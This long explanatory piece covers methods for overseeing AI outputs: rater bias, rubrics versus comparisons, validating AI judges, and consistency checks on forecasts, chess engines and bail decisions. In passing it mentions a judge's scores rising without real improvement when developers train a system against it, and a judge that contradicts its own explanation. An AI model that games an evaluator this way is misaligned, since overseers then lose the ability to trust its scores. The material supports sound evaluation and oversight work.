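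In a study by Chen and colleagues, people said a human had made their favourite picture 76.6 per cent of the time, while other people said this about the same pictures 54.6 per cent of the time. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone. The difference was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites. Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, and 80 per cent of those believed a human had made it.

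The test can't show whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they enjoy it. An experiment with poems shows that beliefs about authorship can affect ratings. Readers were randomly assigned to be told that either a named poet or an AI program had written the poems, and the poet's name raised ratings by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that effect may come from the poet's fame. Readers who were told nothing about authorship rated poems 0.89 points higher when they thought a person had written them, although on average they preferred the AI poems.

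Overseers should hide the source of each output from raters, but raters will still guess. Asking them afterwards what they guessed reveals a possible bias but not its direction. A better test is to randomly vary the source label on the same outputs, measure how much the scores change, and then tell the raters the truth. Doing this with the MFA readers would help to show whether they disliked the prompted models' writing itself or the fact that models wrote it.

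### What an overseer can still check

An overseer can look for defects even when nobody can say which of two good stories is better. In Saakyan and colleagues' study, writers recorded separately whether each expression made sense and whether it was original, so a reader who enjoys strange prose can still flag a sentence that doesn't make sense.

Raters also need a separate question about whether the work fits the brief. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 people to compare pairs of AI images overall and on six attributes, including beauty, anatomy and whether the requested objects were present. The overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the objects. A rater who is asked only which picture is better may therefore choose an attractive one that omits something the brief requested.

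An overseer who judges outputs one at a time cannot tell how similar they are. The overseer can instead collect 200 stories written to the same brief, count how many share a heroine's name, an opening image or a final twist, and compare the counts with those for 200 human writers. Using several AI judges to select the best stories may not restore variety, because the judges may have similar tastes. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, had 28 versions of AI models from several developers rank music videos by 14 K-pop groups. Their agreement corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.76 between two models' rankings, depending on the group. Six models that ranked songs by sound agreed much less.

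An overseer can check whether the system respects a preference that the user has stated. Code can check "under 300 words", but judging whether a story is "less sentimental" takes taste, and the user is the best judge of what they meant. The overseer can have the system write ten pairs of stories, one with the instruction and one without, and ask the user to pick the less sentimental story in each pair without knowing which is which. Someone guessing would get nine or more right only about 1 per cent of the time. If the user prefers the more sentimental versions, they can change the instruction.

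## Scoring by rubric, by comparison and by AI judge

A user who picks the less sentimental of two stories is making a comparative judgement. Raters can also score each output alone, either with one overall mark or with a rubric, a list of criteria that they score separately before adding up the scores. An overseer has to choose among these methods and then decide whether an AI model can do some of the scoring.

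### Turning comparisons into a scale

A single comparison shows only that a rater preferred one output to another. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, combines many comparisons into a scale. It gives each output i a strength θ_i and assumes that a rater prefers i to j with probability

P(i beats j) = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j)).

Only the differences between strengths matter, so people usually fix the strengths to add up to zero. Suppose 30 lawyers compare three briefs:

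| Pair | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 prefer A, 10 prefer B | 2 to 1 |
| B and C | 20 prefer B, 10 prefer C | 2 to 1 |
| A and C | 24 prefer A, 6 prefer C | 4 to 1 |

The best-fitting strengths are 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C. In this model the odds multiply, so the first two results predict odds of 2 × 2 = 4 for the third. Raters can therefore compare only a fraction of the 4,950 pairs that a hundred outputs form, as long as the comparisons link all the outputs. If the lawyers had preferred C to A by 20 to 10, no set of strengths would fit well, perhaps because they were judging different pairs by different qualities.

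The strengths are only relative, so one of the three briefs would still come first even if all of them cited invented cases. An overseer who needs to know whether a brief is fit to file can include one that experienced lawyers consider just good enough and see which of the others beat it.

Comparison also works poorly for some qualities. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) had people judge whether chatbot replies were reasonable. In a pilot study, annotators saw each reply as either reasonable or not, and they struggled to rank two reasonable ones. Forcing them to choose added noise, so the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about each reply instead.

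### How weights and omissions change a ranking

Rubrics differ in how finely they break down an assessment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions on a scale, from atomic ones, which ask a yes-or-no question for each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a common way to combine the answers, which is to add the weights of the criteria that an output meets, subtract any penalties, and divide by the total weight available.

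The weights and the choice of criteria can each reverse a ranking. In this example, two briefs keep the same answers throughout:

| Criterion | Brief A | Brief B | Equal weights | Substance weighted more | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the leading precedents | Yes | Yes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers the opponent's best argument | Yes | No | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sets out the facts in order | No | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
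| Follows the court's format | No | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discloses the damaging authority | No | Yes | – | – | 3 |
| **Score of A** | | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| **Score of B** | | | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

B wins with equal weights, A wins when substance counts for more, and B wins again once someone remembers to consider the damaging authority. More raters would not have corrected the omission, because they would all have used the same four criteria.

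Adding up points also lets minor strengths offset a fatal flaw. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which scores AI agents on everyday online tasks, guards against this. An agent passes a task only if its weighted score is at least 85 per cent and no part of the work scores below 3 out of 5.

### What happened when lawyers used both methods

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work for each task at three levels of quality, following instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including precision and nuance. Each lawyer assessed some tasks with a rubric and others by comparison, for a total of 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

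The team pooled the judgements on each task and measured how closely the resulting order matched the intended one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for a rubric score.

The gap between comparison and rubric scoring is much smaller for single judgements. Individual comparisons favoured the higher-quality output 66.9 per cent of the time, and individual lawyers' rubric scores did so 54.2 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. Pooling judgements widens the gap. With about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time if each comparison is independent and right 67 per cent of the time. At 54 per cent, the majority is right only about 64 per cent of the time. An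 overseer who has only one lawyer per brief should therefore expect comparison to have the smaller advantage found for single judgements.

Length may account for much of that advantage. The higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. To test this, the model produced a new version of the weaker output in 300 of the pairs, making it longer than the excellent one, and lawyers judged those pairs again. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. If being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, its win rate at equal length would be halfway between, at 57 per cent. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2 per cent, although nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The lawyers were not necessarily wrong to favour longer work, since it may contain more useful analysis.

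The quality levels were also artificial. One model wrote everything and was told to raise or lower all six qualities together, whereas a real lawyer's work may be precise but shallow. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences between levels realistic, but telling a model to write excellent work doesn't guarantee that the result is better.

The rubrics themselves may not have suited the task. When the team compared outputs from different levels one criterion at a time, they received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Penalties caused a further problem when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used the same rubrics:

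| Intended level | Average points earned | Average points deducted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent work earned the most points before deductions but finished last after them. The model had instructions to deduct points for every instance of a fault, so a longer document could lose more points even if it had no more faults per page. Without the deductions, the excellent work beat the intermediate work on 83 per cent of tasks instead of 37 per cent. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own rubric scores.

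Rubrics still have an important advantage over comparisons because they can show why a brief lost, for example because it ignored a precedent. Another lawyer can check that entry, and the developers can try to fix the fault. Yang and colleagues make this case themselves, and suggest that raters could use a rubric as a guide while comparing outputs.

### Who writes the rubric

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the accuracy of judgements depends on who wrote the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a rubric for each pair from the user's instruction, without seeing the answers. On 100 randomly chosen pairs, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, human evaluators picked the better answer 92 per cent of the time with the human-written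 rubrics, but only 61 per cent with rubrics written by Google's Gemini.

AI judges showed a similar gap. Seven models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human-written rubrics than with their own.

The models' rubrics often omitted the criterion that should have decided which answer was better. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57 per cent however many rubrics it generated.

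The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work, because the team selected pairs that tend to mislead judges. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini was right only 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. People's preferences also defined the right answers, which may favour rubrics written by people, and newer models may write better rubrics. Even so, an expert should check a model's draft rubric for missing requirements.

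A judge may fail to follow even a good rubric. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The AI judge noted that one answer was incomplete but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

These results suggest a rough guide:

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | A quality that is either present or absent | It doesn't rank the acceptable outputs |
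| Comparison | Ranking work whose quality people recognise but can't fully describe | It gives no reasons, and the winner may still be bad |
| Rubric | Work that someone has to justify or repair | It misses whatever its authors left out |

### Validating an AI judge

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares model outputs. Its main attraction is its low cost. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) paid about $237 for nearly 130,000 AI judgements, less than a fifth of a cent each.

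An overseer can check whether an AI judge's assessments are good enough by having people assess the same outputs. As with human raters, raw agreement can mislead. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three datasets. On MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 85 per cent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51.

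Norman and colleagues attribute this difference to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If the first and second answers win equally often, 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.7. The rest probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes pairs that the experts called equal, while kappa appears to include them. A validation report should therefore explain how ties were counted.

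An AI judge that does well on one dataset may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. An overseer therefore needs to validate the judge on the task it will be used for.

The overseer also needs to know how well people agree with one another. In Huang and colleagues' validation, GPT-5.4 and two annotators scored 72 parts of agents' work. The judge's average kappa with the annotators was 0.628, close to the 0.642 between the two annotators. On whether web pages supported the agents' claims, kappa was 0.709 between the judge and the annotators and 0.810 between the annotators, so the judge was a weaker substitute for a person for this check.

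*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such comparisons are often unfair. Researchers commonly compare the judge with the median of several people's ratings, but compare people with one another. The median is steadier than any one person's rating, so it is easier to match. He and colleagues instead held out each person in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others. On three datasets about software, the best judge from each original study agreed with people less well than a held-out person did. Three newer models were not consistently better.

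### Known biases

The order of two outputs may influence a judge that compares them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two summaries changed which one the judge preferred in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge. In Norman and colleagues' tests, however, 17 of the 21 judges preferred the first answer between 44 and 56 per cent of the time.

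Part of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. If a judge always favours the first position in 12 per cent of pairs and the second position in another 12 per cent, it has no average bias, but swapping the order changes its verdict in 24 per cent of pairs. Repeating the test in the same order doesn't reveal the problem. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts each time, yet its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between positions. An overseer should run every pair in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie.

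Evidence about how length affects AI judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their judges. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges asked to rate verbosity relied much more on length than people did, with a correlation of 0.87 between their ratings and length, against 0.44 for human ratings.

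Length can also make a judge's success hard to interpret. On the legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the output intended to be better in 89 per cent of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. A program that always picked the longer output would have scored 99 per cent, so the result is weak evidence that the model has better legal judgement than the lawyers.

AI judges may also favour their own work, a tendency known as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes earlier research on it. To reduce this bias, an overseer can use a judge from another developer and hide the source of each output, as with human raters.

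People share some of these weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI judges and people. An overseer can test a judge for this by adding a fake reference to an answer and checking whether the score rises.

### Where people already agree

AI judges tend to match people best on cases where people agree with one another. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an AI judge to classify how models respond when a user disagrees with them. For most questions, the judge matched the two human annotators on 84 to 96 per cent of the cases where they agreed. The exception was a question about what happened to the model's original claim, which had four possible answers. There, the judge matched them on only 44.9 per cent of such cases. Merging the four answers into two, "kept" and "dropped", raised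 this to 85.2 per cent.

One reason is that the cases people agree on are often clearer. Another is that a judge can't match everyone when people disagree. If three raters split two to one on a yes-or-no question, a verdict can match at most two of them.

Disagreement between AI judges is useful for deciding which cases a person should check. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used two AI judges to mark answers to riddles. When the judges disagreed, human annotators also disagreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent when the judges agreed. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so the second judge added less evidence than an independent one would have. People who checked only the disputed cases would miss the shared errors.

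In some studies, AI judges appear to outperform people on contested cases, but He and colleagues explain how selecting those cases can create this impression. Suppose an overseer picks the cases on which two people gave opposite yes-or-no answers. A third person, or even a judge answering at random, will always agree with one of the two. That judge therefore appears to agree with people better than they agree with each other. When He and colleagues had a held-out person judge code summaries in the AI's place, that person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo on one criterion.

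### When AI judges agree with one another

AI judges may agree with each other without agreeing with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges rated how comprehensively models reasoned about human rights cases. The judges agreed with each other more (alpha of 0.41) than three human annotators did (0.09), but across the study's ratings, each judge's correlation with the human average was only 0.16 to 0.33.

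Noise in the human average limited how well any judge could correlate with it. If one annotator's reliability is 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge whose scores matched the annotators' shared view exactly would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23). The judges fell short of that, but their low correlations exaggerate how far they were from the shared view.

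Han and Kim tested whether clearer criteria would bring AI judges closer to people. They divided the rubrics of three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and had five judges from three companies apply them. A model then rewrote 23 criteria on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it also rewrote 23 drawn at random from the rest. Han and Kim used human ratings only to evaluate the results, not to choose or edit the criteria.

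On SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, rewriting the contested criteria raised the judges' alpha from 0.577 to 0.646. The control had little effect. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (difference −0.007, 95 per cent interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, one of medical conversations and one of general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's criteria.

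A likely explanation is that a vague criterion can be read in several ways, and the model rewriting it could not know which reading the human experts had used. The rewrite could make the judges agree on a reading, but not necessarily the right one. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, and then using a small set of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

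The experiment doesn't rule out a small gain, and three of the five judges came from the same company as the model that rewrote the criteria. On the medical dataset, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15 per cent of cases.

### Accepting and withdrawing an AI judge

Before relying on an AI judge, an overseer can take five steps:

1. **Set the limits in advance.** Decide how many bad outputs the judge may pass and how many good ones it may reject, since the two mistakes rarely cost the same.
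2. **Collect human judgements.** Have at least three suitable people independently assess a random sample of real outputs. Include enough bad ones. A judge that catches all of 60 bad briefs could still miss up to about 5 per cent of bad briefs in use.
3. **Compare the judge with a held-out person.** Do this separately for cases on which people agree and cases on which they split. Check also that the people can be trusted, for example by planting known flaws.
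4. **Test for biases.** Swap the order, pad answers with empty text, change the formatting and hide the authors. None of these should change many verdicts.
5. **Limit the approval.** Accept the judge only for the task, rubric, prompt and model version that it was tested with, and keep sending people a random sample of its verdicts along with the cases it finds hard.

The overseer should stop relying on the judge, at least until someone has investigated, if any of these signs appear:

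- The judge exceeds the error limits on a new human-labelled sample.
- Its scores rise but people see no improvement in the outputs. This can happen when developers train a system against the judge.
- Swapping the order or adding empty text changes more verdicts than it did in the original tests.
- Its explanations contradict its verdicts. In Han and Kim's preliminary checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained why a response failed a criterion and then marked the criterion as met.
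- The provider changes the underlying model, or the system starts to produce work unlike the validation sample.

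## Checking a system's answers against one another

People can sometimes show that a system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer to any of the questions they asked. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody knows the correct probabilities, but a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

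A consistency check applies the same reasoning to any task. The overseer looks for a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between their correct outputs, and then tests whether the outputs of the system f also stand in that relation:

if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A violation proves that at least one of the outputs is wrong. It doesn't show which one, or what the right answer would be.

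### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing and use it to get around the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in a 1998 technical report that later appeared online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). They suggested generating new tests from those a program seemed to pass. For example, if a sorting program returns a plausible list, a tester can shuffle the input and run the program again. The output should stay the same.

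In the terms of Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, the original list is the source input and the shuffled list is the follow-up input. An overseer can work in five steps:

1. **Choose a relation.** Mirroring a street photograph, for instance, should not change how many pedestrians a detector finds.
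2. **Confirm that it holds in the domain.** Mirroring would be a bad test for a system that reads road signs, because it turns a "keep left" arrow into "keep right".
3. **Generate pairs.** The source inputs need no labels, and a program or a language model can produce the follow-ups.
4. **Set a tolerance.** Decide how far two outputs may differ before the difference counts as a violation.
5. **Inspect violations.** Have a person look at a sample to find out whether the system or the test was at fault.

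The second and fourth steps can take expertise. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested neural networks that predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder. Mirroring the scene should mirror the flow, but only if the geometry and the conditions at the boundaries are symmetrical. In their main case the symmetry was only approximate, so they did not treat the relation as an exact requirement. For air flowing around a wing, they rejected a conservation rule that assumes the fluid can't be compressed. They also required the tolerance to exceed the measurement error. If a flow measurement is accurate to 1 per cent, a violation of half a per cent is not evidence of a fault.

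### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed the method for overseeing systems that are better at a task than any person. Its main example was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that scores each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). People can see whether Leela wins its games, but they can't tell whether an individual score is right.

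The rules of chess imply relations that a system's scores should satisfy. When a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the position makes no difference to the game, but Leela's scores for such equivalent positions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. A position's score should also barely change after the best move. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black no chance.

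Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used an algorithm that modified positions to make the scores more inconsistent, and found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as in random positions.

They also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. In 10.9 per cent of pairs, its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2, missing 1 by more than the threshold of 0.2. On a check of Bayes' rule, which links the conditional probabilities of two events, 58.8 per cent of cases exceeded the same threshold. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the Bayes measure is a square root, so any discrepancy above 0.04 exceeds the threshold.

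Telling GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite lowered negation failures to 2.9 per cent. But failures on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. An overseer who corrects one kind of inconsistency should therefore repeat the other checks.

The third task was deciding whether to grant bail. People disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks a worse criminal record should improve a suspect's chances. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 suspects and made ten altered versions of each, changing the number of earlier crimes or the seriousness of the latest one. For 78 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

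### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

Consistency checks are well suited to forecasting because an overseer can apply the laws of probability immediately, while the outcome may not be known for years. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, with the example of a forecaster that gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. At those probabilities, the forecaster should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects 1.10 and pays out 1, for a sure profit of 0.10.

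The same figures limit how accurate the forecaster can be. The correct probabilities add up to 1, so the two errors total at least 0.1, and at least one forecast is off by 0.05 or more.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses guaranteed profits of this kind to put ten checks on one scale. Its measure treats inconsistencies near 0 or 1 as more serious. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation score about 0.01, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.06, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. The paper sets the tolerance at 0.01 on this measure, since a forecaster may reasonably say 48 per cent on one run and 50 per cent on the next. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the tolerance on 58 per cent of the negation pairs based on questions from forecasting websites.

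Paleka and colleagues then asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. This table shows how strongly inconsistency went together with a worse Brier score:

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
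|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency can therefore help an overseer rank forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes, but some checks are much more useful than others. The study covered a limited range of forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

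Whether an overseer asks the questions separately or together also matters. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasts. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. With all the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10 per cent of cases and Gemma 4 in one of 30.

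A model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them, so an overseer looking for errors should ask related questions in separate conversations. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple consistency measures. If those models gave probabilities for all of an event's possible outcomes together, that might explain the scores.

### Counting the errors

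Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 pairs of answers, with no answer in more than one pair, and finds that 120 pairs violate the relation. Each of those 120 pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 120 of the 2,000 answers (6 per cent) are wrong.

The result sets no upper limit on the number of errors. Both answers may be wrong in a violated pair or a consistent one, so all 2,000 could be wrong. The range is only slightly narrower for yes-or-no questions whose two answers should match, because exactly one answer in each violated pair is then wrong. The total in that case lies between 120 and 1,880.

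When inconsistent pairs share answers, there can be more violations than errors. For example, if one answer disagrees with the answers to ten paraphrases of the same question, there are ten violations but perhaps only one error. The guaranteed minimum number of errors is the size of the smallest set of answers that includes at least one from every violation.

In the bail decisions, violations affected 78 of the 1,560 suspects, or 5 per cent. But the model made 11 decisions about each suspect, one on the original record and ten on altered ones. The violations therefore show only that at least 78 of the 17,160 decisions were wrong, a minimum error rate of less than half of 1 per cent.

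### False alarms

These minimums assume that every violation is real, but many are not when language models or simple programs rewrite the inputs. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 relations, and 18 per cent ended in a violation. They inspected 967 of these by hand and judged 62 per cent to be real faults.

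Bad follow-up inputs were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, a program meant to add a small spelling mistake to a question about the capital of Chile turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms arose because the relation did not suit the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review, for instance, may properly raise its positivity score.

Comparing free-text answers caused further trouble. One model twice replied that a question had no known answer, but it used different words each time, and the comparison program counted the replies as different answers. Some questions also had more than one right answer. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

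Repeating the tests didn't separate real faults from false alarms, because rerunning a badly written follow-up doesn't correct it. When Cho and colleagues reran the violations, 21 per cent of the real faults and 23 per cent of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs.

If the overseer in the earlier example found that 62 per cent of the 120 violations were real, the estimated minimum would fall from 120 errors to about 74. But that percentage is not a reliable estimate for other tasks, because Cho and colleagues inspected up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often. To estimate the percentage for their own task, an overseer needs to check a random sample of the violations found there.

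Filtering the pairs beforehand can reduce the false alarms. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used a second model to judge whether each version of a text followed from the other, and discarded pairs that scored too low. People who reviewed the accepted pairs mostly agreed that the correct label had not changed. The filter still needs human checks. In one of the paper's examples, the description of a film changed from "provides a fresh perspective" to a "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the pair still scored 0.65 out of 1 for having the same meaning.

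### Why passing proves little

A system that always gives the same answer passes every test that requires the answer to stay the same. The sorting program that always returns an empty list passes the shuffling test, and a pedestrian detector that never reports anyone would pass the mirroring test.

A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes the paraphrase and negation checks. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, but it gives 0.5 for both events happening. An overseer should therefore include checks that require the answer to change. A forecaster that passes every check may still be wrong about everything. For example, someone certain of a false but coherent story about the next election can give perfectly consistent probabilities.

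A check can also miss particular faults. Li and colleagues planted ten faults in the system that predicts fluid flow. One of their checks renumbered the points of the grid, which should not affect the prediction. It detected none of the ten, because the faulty predictions also stayed the same after the renumbering. Other checks responded to some of the faults. Planted faults can test a set of checks just as they test human raters.

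Labelled data gives another estimate of how many errors the checks miss. In Cho and colleagues' tests on natural language inference, where answers are easy to compare, the source answer was wrong about 29 per cent of the time, according to the dataset's labels. The checks reported a violation in only about one in five of those cases. A model that misunderstands a sentence often misunderstands its paraphrase in the same way.

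### The consistency dilemma

Many AI systems now review their own work, so their developers want models to apply the same standard when writing an answer and when checking it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this consistency in ten models. They asked each model to produce something with a stated property, then asked it whether the result had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to answer it.

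They compared these scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes from a physician-validated collection. The more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy on medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, the fitted relationship implies that a model scoring 0.2 higher has about 25 per cent higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

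One possible explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they see. On a test where "yes" counts as the consistent answer, such a model looks very consistent, and it would also approve its own bad advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. Much of the association also depends on one of their 12 tests, in which a model gives an answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. The incomplete explanation resembles a common mistake in the medical collection, where a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a warning about when to seek urgent care.

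The analysis used 440 combinations of model and medical concept, but the evidence is closer to ten data points, one per model. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66), so the result comes from differences between models. Four of the ten models came from OpenAI and probably share some weaknesses. The reported p-value of 0.036 accounts for the grouping by model, but p-values of this kind tend to be too low when there are only ten groups.

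Choosing among these ten models by consistency alone would have tended to favour those more prone to these mistakes, so consistency does not guarantee reliability. The study can't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes, or that the pattern would hold for other models or other kinds of work. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, although they measured whether forecasts fit together, not whether models approved their own work. An overseer who wants to use consistency as a proxy for accuracy should first test whether more consistent models are more accurate on labelled cases from the same task.

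### Training for coherence without labels

Developers can also use inconsistency as a training signal. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets against it, known as a Dutch book, guarantees a profit. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a penalty based on this theorem, equal to the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. If a system forecasts a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't, the penalty is 0.05, because staking half a unit against each forecast gains 0.05 either way. A computer can calculate the penalty for a large set of related questions without knowing any of the answers, and training can then push it towards zero.

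The main objection is that many different sets of answers can be coherent. Take ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, each paired with its negation. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer them all without contradiction, and only one is right. Links between the questions reduce the number, but rarely to one. If A implies B, for example, three of the four possible pairs of answers remain. A nineteenth-century physicist's beliefs about the aether could have been coherent and still false. Andrews accepts this limit and recommends using the penalty alongside other training signals.

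The same difficulty affects attempts to work out which statements a model represents as true from its internal activity. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes earlier work that used unlabeled statements to train probes, which are small classifiers that read this activity. The training rewarded a probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 meets this condition, so the training also has to reward confident answers. But a probe that gives every true statement 0.1 and every false one 0.9 meets both requirements. Testing the probe on a few statements already known to be true or false would expose the reversal. The test might not expose a probe that had learned what most people believe, unless it included some popular misconceptions.

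Experiments with forecasts suggest that consistency checks help most when combined with known outcomes. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on others. An inconsistent pair of forecasts can be repaired in several ways, all equally valid under the rules of probability. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, the forecasts could become 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, or something in between, depending on which of the originals had better evidence behind it.

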